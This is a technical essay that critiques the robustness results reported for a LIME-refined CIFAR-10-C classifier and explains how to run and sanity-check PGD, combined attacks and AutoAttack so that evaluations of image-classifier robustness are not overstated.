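A good attack should find more errors as ε grows. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the refined network's mean accuracy falls by 24.4 points under PGD but by only 4.7 under FGSM. At ε = 0.03, for at least 22% of the images, PGD causes an error and FGSM does not.

The undefended baseline also has a gap between the attacks, 20.4 points at the same limit, because PGD is the stronger attack. A gap therefore does not show that refinement caused the problem. But the baseline's accuracy under FGSM falls from 70.30% to 22.21%, while the refined network's barely changes.

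The refined network's results are more typical on clean images. Its accuracy under FGSM falls from 72.59% to 50.05% over the same range. An earlier version, *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024), reports the same FGSM figures and a PGD accuracy of 39.15% at ε = 0.03, so the gap between the two attacks is 10.9 points. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 12.1 points on clean images at that limit for a different network trained with PGD. A gap of this size is therefore not unusual, but the refined network's gap on corrupted images is about twice as large.

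### The fog results

Fog is the exception among the twelve corruptions. The figures are again percentages.

| Attack | Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Baseline | 28.49 | 10.64 | 6.84 |
| FGSM | Refined | 57.69 | 57.08 | 57.48 |
| PGD | Baseline | 4.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| PGD | Refined | 34.31 | 7.42 | 2.01 |

Tripling the limit barely changes the refined network's accuracy under FGSM, which even rises slightly between ε = 0.02 and 0.03. But PGD succeeds on 98% of the fog images at ε = 0.03, so FGSM misses errors on at least 55% of them. At this limit, refinement improves accuracy on fog by 50.6 points under FGSM and by 2.0 points under PGD.

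FGSM has stopped working here, but the table does not show why. Completely vanished gradients are an unlikely cause, because they would normally have stopped PGD too. The margin could dip along the FGSM direction, but FGSM does no better at 0.01 or 0.02 than at 0.03, so none of those three points lies in a dip that the others miss. The errors may lie in directions that PGD can reach but FGSM cannot.

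Adversarial training could explain why the refined network starts with lower accuracy on fog than on other corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training significantly lowers accuracy on severe fog and contrast corruptions, and Kireev and colleagues observed the same weakness. This does not explain why the network's accuracy stays flat under FGSM but collapses under PGD.

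Fog also distorts the averages. Wang and colleagues write that the refined network's results vary less between corruptions than the baseline's. This is true at ε = 0.01, but under PGD at ε = 0.02 the refined network's standard deviation is 21.41 points, against 5.78 for the baseline. Leaving out fog would reduce that to about 3 points. It would also cut the refined network's gap between FGSM and PGD from 2.3 points to 0.4 at ε = 0.01, and from 6.9 to 3.0 at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.03, the largest limit, the gap would still be 19.0 points, so FGSM is weaker than PGD there on other corruptions too.

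### Higher accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones

Corruption normally makes an attacker's task easier, as the *OODRobustBench* results showed. Wang and colleagues' results at ε = 0.01 run the other way.

| Network | FGSM, clean | FGSM, corrupted | PGD, clean | PGD, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.29 | 70.30 | 44.06 | 50.47 |
| Refined | 72.59 | 87.15 | 71.41 | 84.81 |

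The individual results are even stranger. Nayyem and colleagues report that the refined network is about 85% accurate on clean, unattacked images. In the later table, it scores more than 87% under PGD on every corruption except fog. If one network produced both sets of results, it recognised corrupted and attacked images better than untouched ones.

The baseline shows the same reversal, so the cause is probably something the two networks share rather than the refinement. Any more specific explanation is conjecture.

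Most likely, Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on corrupted images. The usual procedure is to train on CIFAR-10 and test on CIFAR-10-C without further training, as in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025). But several of the same researchers trained on corrupted images in a related paper, *Explainability-Driven Defense* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different explanation tool, Grad-CAM. They took 90,000 images from CIFAR-10-C for training and 20,000 for testing. Their undefended network also did better under PGD at ε = 0.01 on corrupted images (12.66%) than on clean ones (8.97%).

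The baseline's results on noise suggest the same conclusion. The baseline in *Explainability-Guided Defense* classifies between 79% and 82% of noisy images correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.01, while the normally trained network of Kireev and colleagues averaged only 74.5% on corrupted images with no attack.

Training on CIFAR-10-C can inflate the scores because the network has already trained on the test corruptions and may also have trained on the test photographs. With nineteen corruptions at five severities, CIFAR-10-C holds 95 versions of each of its 10,000 photographs. A random selection of 90,000 training images would include, on average, about nine other versions of each test image, all with the correct label. *Explainability-Driven Defense* describes balancing the corruptions between the training and test sets but doesn't mention keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set.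 If the LIME experiments used a similar split, their scores would be weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar images. The comparison between the baseline and refined networks might still be fair, since both would have had the same advantage.

Other explanations are possible:

- **Different units.** Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25. A limit of 0.01 applied after that step is only about 0.0025 of the original pixel range. If the corrupted images went through this step and the clean ones did not, the attack on the corrupted images would have been four times smaller.
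- **Different denominators.** An evaluator might attack only the images that a network already classifies correctly, and report the share that survives. This raises the score most where the network makes many mistakes to begin with.
- **Masked gradients.** Both attacks may work less well near corrupted images. This is the only one of these explanations on which the networks have more undiscovered errors near corrupted images than near clean ones.

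Using fewer PGD steps on the corrupted images would not be enough to explain the reversal, because it also appears with FGSM, which always takes one step. Testing only the mildest severity would not be enough either. That would make the corrupted images nearly as easy to classify as clean ones, but there is no obvious reason it would make them easier.

### Missing information

*Explainability-Guided Defense* is eight pages long, which may explain some of its omissions. The table lists what an evaluator would need and what the group's other papers provide.

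| Missing from the paper | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|
| PGD steps, step size and restarts | Nayyem and colleagues give 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.03, with no settings for the smaller limits and no mention of restarts |
| Severity of the corruptions | Nothing |
| Accuracy on corrupted images without an attack | Nayyem and colleagues give about 70% for the refined network and up to about 75% for the baseline |
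| A network trained on FGSM images without LIME | Nothing; *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* has a PGD-trained network, tested on clean images |
| Any attack other than FGSM and PGD | Nothing |
| Seven of the nineteen corruptions | Nayyem and colleagues quote a few individual results |
| Code | *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* links to code, but for its own method |

Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 2 January 2026 with no link to code in its abstract or comments. They do not state the ε they used for the FGSM training images, so a reader cannot tell whether the test limits lie inside or outside the range the network trained on.

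The 2024 settings may not apply to the 2026 table. The FGSM results on clean CIFAR-10 images match exactly between the two papers, but the results on corrupted images do not. For speckle noise under PGD at ε = 0.01, the baseline scores 41.52% in the 2024 paper and 67.96% in the 2026 paper. Nayyem and colleagues write that the refined network scores between 64% and 71% on all corruptions under PGD at ε = 0.03, whereas the 2026 table has 53.06% for Gaussian blur and 2.01% for fog. Someone probably reran the experiments, perhaps with different settings.

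The 2024 paper's printed formula for PGD takes the gradient at the original image on every step. With 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.03, this formula would produce exactly the same image as FGSM. The two attacks gave different results, so the formula is probably a misprint, but only the code could confirm that.

The accuracy without an attack is the most troubling figure in the earlier paper. Nayyem and colleagues report that the refined network reaches around 70% on most corruptions without an attack, but 90.72% on brightness and 89.32% on speckle noise under PGD. An attack should not raise accuracy by some twenty points. Attacking only correctly classified images would explain the difference, and label leaking might too. In either case, readers would misinterpret the accuracy under attack.

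The choice of corruptions matters too. Wang and colleagues describe CIFAR-10-C as having nineteen corruptions but tabulate twelve. They leave out brightness, saturation, spatter and the whole digital group (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Contrast is the most important omission because it often behaves like fog. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, which tabulates all nineteen, the undefended network does worst on contrast and fog under attack at ε = 0.01. If the refined network did as badly on contrast as on fog, adding contrast would lower its mean PGD accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 60.4% to 55.9%. Adding the other six corruptions might raise it again.

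Without an FGSM-trained network for comparison, we can't tell whether LIME contributed anything. Wang and colleagues change three things at once and compare the result with a network that has none of them. Their conclusion mentions ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, but the paper reports none. Other researchers' results suggest that FGSM training could account for much of the gain. Using FGSM training with a random start, Wong, Rice and Kolter reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% under PGD on clean images at 8/255, a slightly larger limit than 0.03. The refined network reached about 85% clean accuracy and 39.15% under PGD. Because the networks and training schedules differ, this shows that a similar result is possible without LIME, not that LIME is useless.

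### The theoretical bound

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the network's answer. A valid bound would be better evidence than any attack. With f_y as the network's score for the correct class and f_j as its score for another class, the bound is

Δ_min ≥ min_{j≠y} ( f_y − f_j ) / L_eff.

L_eff is the norm of the gradient of f_y with the entries for the flagged features set to zero. The derivation starts from the full gradient and drops those entries on the grounds that training has made them small. But the entries are not zero, and an attacker can still change the flagged pixels, so dropping the entries makes L_eff too small and the bound too large.

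For a linear model with a margin of 1 and an ℓ∞ limit, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute gradients. If the unflagged pixels contribute 20 to that sum and 2,000 flagged pixels contribute 0.01 each, the total is 40. A perturbation of 1/40 = 0.025 per pixel then brings the margin to zero, but the formula gives a minimum of 1/20 = 0.05. The derivation also assumes that the network is linear around each image, which the fog results give reason to doubt. The bound therefore cannot certify the network, though it may help to motivate the method.

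Refinement may well have made the network more robust, and a fuller account of the experiments could resolve several of these oddities. But the table alone does not establish how large the gain is or whether it came from LIME.

### A checklist for any results table

- **Training attack:** Did the researchers test with the attack they trained on? Give more weight to the other attacks.
- **Perturbation limits:** Does accuracy fall as ε grows? If it stays flat well above zero while a stronger attack succeeds, or if it rises, the weaker attack is missing errors.
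- **Gap between attacks:** How far apart are FGSM and PGD, and is the gap similar for the baseline?
- **Individual rows:** Does any corruption break the pattern of the average? Which corruptions and severities are missing?
- **Order of the scores:** Is accuracy under attack below accuracy without it, and lower on corrupted images than on clean ones? If not, look for a difference in data, units or denominators.
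- **Training data:** Did the network see the test corruptions, or other versions of the test photographs?
- **Attack settings:** Do the researchers give the norm, pixel scale, number of steps, step size and restarts?
- **Baseline:** Is there a network with the same adversarial training but without the new component?
- **Other versions:** Do earlier drafts and released code agree with the table?

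## Running PGD so that a failed attack is noticed

An evaluator who has the trained model can rerun the attack instead of judging it from a table. A failed attack does not prove robustness, so a good run needs settings that give PGD a fair chance of finding errors, and checks that would reveal whether it is missing any.

### Choosing the settings

A sensible start at ε = 8/255 is 50 steps of size 2/255 from each of 10 random points within the limit. Li and colleagues used this attack on their FGSM-trained networks. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly after all ten attempts. At other limits, the step size α should stay at ε/4, which gives 0.0025 at ε = 0.01 and 0.0075 at ε = 0.03.

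Steps that are too large can jump over errors. In the one-dimensional example, where the model is wrong only in the middle of the path, PGD with a step of ε goes from the image to the limit in one step. The gradient there points back, so the next step returns to the image, and the attack alternates between two correctly classified points however long it runs. Using the same step at every limit can cause this problem, because a step of 2/255 is a quarter of a limit of 8/255 but 78% of a limit of 0.01. If Nayyem and colleagues kept their step of 0.01 when they tested at ε = 0.01, it was as large as the limit.

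Steps can also be too small or too few. PGD may have to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, a distance of 2ε. Fifty steps of ε/4 cover 12.5ε, which leaves room for changes of direction. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined an ensemble of networks whose developers had used 10 steps of 0.003 at ε = 0.031. Those steps add up to only 0.03, so an attack starting from the image cannot reach the limit. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

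No number of steps is always enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, but cites one case that needed a million. It adds that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Random starts help when the gradient at the image itself is useless or leads the attack to a point where it gets stuck. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten. If each start had a 20% chance of fooling the model on a vulnerable image, ten independent starts would succeed 89% of the time. Real starts are not independent, so recording how many new images each one fools helps show whether ten are enough. If the tenth start still fools the model on several new images, more starts are needed.

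PGD also needs a loss to increase. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the training loss. The alternative is the margin loss,

L = max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y,

where z_y is the model's score for the correct class and z_j its score for another. Its gradient does not vanish on overconfident models, as that of cross-entropy can. Neither loss is always better. Pintor and colleagues compared them using a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Against defensive distillation, cross-entropy left accuracy at 99% and the margin loss cut it to 0%. Against a network with an added "reject" class, cross-entropy reached 2% and the margin loss only 20%. Five starts with each loss cost no more than ten with one.

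A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen wrong class instead of lowering the score of the correct one. The untargeted attack is easier in theory because any misclassification counts as success, but Carlini and colleagues note that targeting every wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice. On CIFAR-10 that means nine runs, which take about as much compute as nine extra starts.

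Even these settings miss some errors. On the networks that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy was roughly three to four percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under their 50-step, 10-start PGD.

### Mistakes in the code

PGD should target the model's actual decision rule and perturb images in the original pixel units. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to small changes. They report that in early experiments they mistakenly left this penalty in the loss that PGD was attacking. The penalty worked against the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were. To keep the attack in pixel units, they undo each image's normalisation, perturb and clip the image, then normalise it again before passing it to the network.

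A less obvious mistake is to keep only the last image the attack produces. PGD can find a misclassified image at step 12 and move back to a correctly classified one by step 50. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence, this discarded a successful attack for 33% of the images. An evaluator can avoid this in any library version by checking the model's prediction after every step and keeping any misclassified image.

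### Sanity checks

Some relationships between results must hold, or nearly hold, for any model. Most of the checks below come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Expected result | Likely meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy barely changes | If it falls, the attack had not converged; if it rises, the code is discarding errors |
| Compare PGD with FGSM | PGD fools more images | Badly chosen step size or faulty code |
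| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It fools fewer images than PGD | Gradient masking |
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy never rises | PGD is missing errors at the larger limits |
| Make ε very large | Accuracy reaches zero | Faulty code or useless gradients |
| Add random noise of the same size | It fools fewer images than PGD | PGD is missing errors that are easy to find |
| Attack an undefended network | Accuracy falls close to zero at 8/255 | Faulty code |

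The evaluator should compare attacks image by image. Two attacks that both leave 60% accuracy may succeed on different images, so each may miss errors that the other finds. If FGSM or random noise succeeds on even a modest number of images where PGD fails, the evaluator should examine those images to find out why PGD failed.

The test without gradients can use attacks that estimate the slope from small changes in the model's scores, or attacks that use only its final answer. These attacks are slow. Carlini and colleagues say that it is not unusual for one to need more than 100,000 queries, so the test has to be limited to a few hundred images. They also warn that these attacks do badly against models with random components, so a failed attack on such a model proves little. RobustBench automates this check and marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if the gradient-free attack finds a lower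 accuracy than the gradient-based ones.

In the large-ε test, robust accuracy can't exceed 10% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model assigns that grey image one class, which is wrong for nine-tenths of the test set because the ten classes are equally common. At ε = 1 the attacker can produce any image, so the attack should always succeed unless the model assigns the same class to every image.

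A sweep over ε should also include small limits. Khan and colleagues used 35 evenly spaced values from 0 to 17/255 on CIFAR-10, but about eight are enough to show a flat or rising stretch like the one in the FGSM results on fog.

The full checklist by Carlini and colleagues sorts problems by severity. The most serious include having no precise threat model, failing to adapt the attack to the defence, and not reporting accuracy without an attack. Less serious problems include too few attack steps and too little variety among the attacks. The last group contains checks that apply only to some defences, such as random-noise search and removing one component at a time. Carlini and colleagues call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy every item. The list was also easy to ignore, and Pintor and colleagues report thirteen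 defences published after it whose robustness had again been overestimated.

### Automatic signs of failure

Pintor and colleagues tried to make such checks harder to skip by measuring what happens during the attack. They define six ways an attack can fail and an automated test for each.

| Failure | Sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Use the scores directly, or approximate the faulty component |
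| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many noisy copies of the image |
| Discarded success | PGD passed through an error but returned a correctly classified image | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished attack | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
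| Wrong target | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

The order matters because a long run is wasted if the gradients are unusable. The evaluator first checks for missing or noisy gradients on a few images (ten in the paper's experiments), then runs the full attack and checks for the next three failures. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, the last test is to remove the limit on perturbation size.

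Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences that had reported high accuracy under attack. Repairing the attacks cut accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 67% to 9% for a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and from 75% to 3% for a network with a "reject" class, which nobody had broken before. None of the signs appeared for an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. Each evaluation used only 100 images, but the drops are too large to be explained by the small sample.

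Their results for six more recent robust networks are harder to interpret. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. These failures show that the attack has a problem, but not that it missed errors at 8/255, the limit that matters for the published scores.

An attack that shows none of the six signs may still have failed. For example, the attack that alternates between the image and the limit would not count as unfinished, because its loss has stopped improving.

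### Planting an error for the attack to find

A more direct test is to give the attack a model that certainly has errors. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the idea into a procedure that keeps almost all of the original network. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

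1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation limit, and others exactly on it.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the output of the layer before the last.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points, including the image itself, from the outer ones. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new two-class network with the original attack and settings.

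Every outer point is now an error within the limit, so an attack that finds no error is too weak. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that obstructs the attack is still there. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores span the same range as the original scores, because very large or small scores can make an attack fail on their own.

The test needs a control because the planted errors might be so common that any search would find them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If PGD succeeds on 95% of the images, that is little evidence that PGD works well when random search succeeds on 90%, but much stronger evidence when random search succeeds on only 5%.

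Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it on eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. This is good evidence that the test detects weak evaluations, but an attack that passes may still miss naturally occurring errors, which may be harder to reach than planted ones.

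For CIFAR-10-C, the points should surround the stored corrupted image. The test is worth running separately on any corruption with odd results, because an attack may work well around noisy images and badly around foggy ones.

### Gradients that round to zero

Gradients can fail even on an undefended model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. When they ran PGD against one of these networks, a ResNet-20, on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000.

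They traced the problem by hand on one image, which a ResNet-20 scored at 49.2 for the correct class and −48.6 for the other. The probability of the wrong class is about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computed probability came out as zero. Cross-entropy's gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it was zero too. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a wrong-class probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is small but usable.

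A sweep over ε revealed the failure, and switching to the margin loss fixed it. The next table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under an automatically tuned version of PGD. "Clear" networks were trained on plainly filled or blank bubbles, and "mixed" networks were also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
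| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, mixed | Margin | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear | Margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

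For the first network, the rising accuracy in the cross-entropy row is a false result at every limit. The VGG-16 looks normal up to 64/255, so a sweep that stopped there would have missed the fault. The last network fails the large-ε check completely under cross-entropy, yet its score at 8/255 is the same with either loss. A failed check is therefore a reason to repair the attack and run it again, but it does not show that the original figure was wrong.

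CIFAR-10-C images are harder to classify than ballot bubbles, so networks will usually be less certain about them. But a training method that inflates a network's scores could produce the same failure. To detect it, the evaluator records the largest absolute value in each image's gradient at each step and counts the images for which that value is exactly zero. This adds almost no computation. Random starts do not reliably prevent the failure, because Mahmood and colleagues note that the gradient can still vanish after the first step.

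### What the path of an attack can show

Since PGD produces an image at every step, an evaluator can also plot how the loss, the gradient and the model's prediction change from step to step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested how well such records indicate robustness. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, using 20-step PGD with ε = 0.1 for one and ε = 0.2 for another. He then recorded the attack's path for 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

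Durgule recorded the two networks' loss curves at ε = 0.1, where their accuracies were similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The average loss after 20 steps was also similar (0.39 and 0.44). At ε = 0.2, however, their PGD accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because one would expect similar curves at an ε where the accuracies are similar.

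His result on gradients is more useful. Early in the attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was still at least as robust at both limits. Gradients that change direction sharply can warn of catastrophic overfitting during FGSM training, but they do not by themselves show that a finished model is weak. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, so the numbers may not hold for CIFAR-10.

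The step at which each image first fails separated the networks more clearly, as expected, since it records the attack's successes directly. It also helps check whether the attack used enough steps. If many images first fail between steps 45 and 50, a longer attack will probably make more fail.

### The cost on CIFAR-10-C

Running PGD from ten starts with 50 steps each takes 500 gradient steps per image. Over the 750,000 images of CIFAR-10-C, that is 375 million forward and backward passes for one model at one limit. A graphics processor that handled 10,000 of these passes a second would need about ten and a half hours. Comparing two models at three limits would take over 62 hours.

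PGD can skip images that the model already misclassifies, and it can stop attacking an image once one start succeeds. This saves the most time on weak models. In the worked example, the baseline kept under 2% accuracy at ε = 0.03, so nearly all its images would drop out early, while the refined network kept 60%. Models that look robust therefore take the longest to test, but giving them fewer starts to save time would bias the comparison in their favour.

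Testing fewer photographs saves more computation. The evaluator can choose 1,000 of the 10,000 test photographs, 100 from each class, and use the same ones for every corruption, severity and model. Differences between results then can't come from one condition having easier photographs, although each score still has some sampling error. In each corruption file, photograph i at severity s is at position 10,000(s − 1) + i, with both i and the position counted from zero.

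A plan for one model at one limit might look like this:

| Stage | Images | Work per image | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | All 750,000 | 1 forward pass | 0.75 million |
| First attack on every condition | 1,000 × 75 | 50 steps with each of two losses | 7.5 million |
| ε sweep | 100 × 15, severity 3 | 50 steps at each of 8 limits | 0.6 million |
| Doubled steps | The same 1,500 | 10 starts of 100 steps | 1.5 million |
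| Planted-error test | The same 1,500 | 10 starts of 50 steps | 0.75 million |
| Random noise | 150 of these | 10,000 forward passes | 1.5 million |
| Full attack on six conditions | 10,000 × 6 | 10 starts of 50 steps | 30 million |

The total is about 43 million passes, roughly a ninth of the full number, even without letting images drop out early. FGSM adds only one step per image, so it can also run on every condition. A gradient-free attack on a few hundred images would add more passes to this total.

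The evaluator should decide beforehand which results are odd enough to justify a full run. These include a large difference between the two losses, images that FGSM fools and PGD doesn't, accuracy that stays flat as ε grows, or a corruption whose results don't follow the pattern of the others. Two of the six full runs should go to conditions picked at random, because a first attack that misses errors on every condition may produce no odd results. If the full attack substantially lowers accuracy on those two as well, the first attack was too weak throughout.

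Both models need full runs on the same six conditions, even if only one model had a strange result. The average over all 75 conditions should use only the first attack's scores, with the full runs reported separately. Replacing only the strange scores would mix two attack strengths in one average, and the model with more strange scores would lose more points because more of its scores would come from the stronger attack.

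## Combining several attacks under one perturbation limit

Every PGD run follows the gradient of a loss, so whatever makes one run fail may make them all fail, even with more steps, more starts and a second loss. An evaluator can reduce this risk by adding attacks that search in other ways. All the attacks must use the same norm and the same ε, because an attack in another norm tests a different claim.

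### Scoring each image by its worst case

Suppose attack A leaves 60% of images correctly classified and attack B leaves 58%. A comparison image by image might look like this:

| | B fails | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 45% | 15% |
| A succeeds | 13% | 27% |

Only 45% of the images survive both attacks. For each of the others, either the model was already wrong or at least one attack found an allowed perturbation that causes an error, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 45%. This figure, called the per-image worst case, is the one to report. Reporting 58%, the lower of the two scores, would ignore the 13% of images that only A can fool, and reporting the average, 59%, would overstate robustness even more.

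The two separate scores don't determine the worst-case accuracy. With scores of 60% and 58%, it could be anywhere from 18%, if the attacks succeed on different images, to 58%, if B succeeds on every image that A does. The evaluator therefore has to record each attack's result for each image, and should also save the perturbed images. A quick check that each one stays within ε, has valid pixel values and is misclassified will catch many coding errors.

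Adding an attack can never raise the worst-case accuracy. Including a weak attack therefore does no harm apart from the extra computing time, though it may add little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) combines FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and the C&W attack. For one network, accuracy was 50.38% under 100-step PGD, 52.05% under C&W, and 49.84% in the worst case over the whole group. Under AutoAttack, it was 48.74%. FGSM and the two versions of PGD use the same loss, so they tend to find the same errors.

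### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its settings are fixed, so evaluators cannot weaken it by tuning it badly. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

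| Attack | What it looks for | Work per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Highest loss within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the ratio loss | A chosen wrong class within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square | An error within ε, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of N steps, checkpoint j comes at step pⱼN, rounded up, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

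pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 ).

For 100 steps, this gives checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two things has happened:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The long first stage explores the allowed region, and the later stages refine the best point. An attack that jumps back and forth between two correctly classified points, as PGD did in the one-dimensional example, would meet the first condition and start taking smaller steps. APGD also uses momentum. Each update goes three-quarters of the way to the point an ordinary step would reach, then adds a quarter of the previous move.

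The second attack uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the scores from highest to lowest, the loss is

DLR = − ( z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

Suppose the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1. The ratio loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 200 gives −800/1,600, which is still −0.5, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would round to zero. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss at −0.5, because the constant cancels in both differences. Neither change to the scores can affect the model's answer.

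The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score z_t of a chosen class, and divides by z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. The new denominator matters when the target is the class in third place, because the original denominator would then equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, the best PGD version lowered average accuracy to 54.84% and APGD lowered it to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the ratio loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step-size rule. Targeted attacks lowered accuracy further on nearly every CIFAR-10 network, usually by one to three points but once by more than twelve.

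FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat, estimates the nearest point on it, and moves there while staying close to the original image. It uses gradients of the class scores, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

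Square needs only the model's scores. It starts by adding stripes of +ε and −ε to the image. It picks a square patch at random, changes the perturbation there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and runs the model again. It keeps the change if the margin falls and undoes it otherwise. The patches shrink as the search continues. Zero, noisy or misleading gradients cannot affect this search, but it is usually weaker than the other three attacks when gradients are reliable.

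### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For 48 of the 49 deterministic ones, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200-step PGD.

The results for individual attacks show why the suite needs variety. The table covers PGD training and random-start FGSM training, both from earlier sections, and three other methods. Level-set training controls where the decision boundary lies, bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images, and k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly under a perturbation limit of 8/255 or 0.031, which are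 almost equal.

| Method | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio | FAB | Square | Worst case | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Random-start FGSM training | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 | 46.06 |
| Level-set training | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
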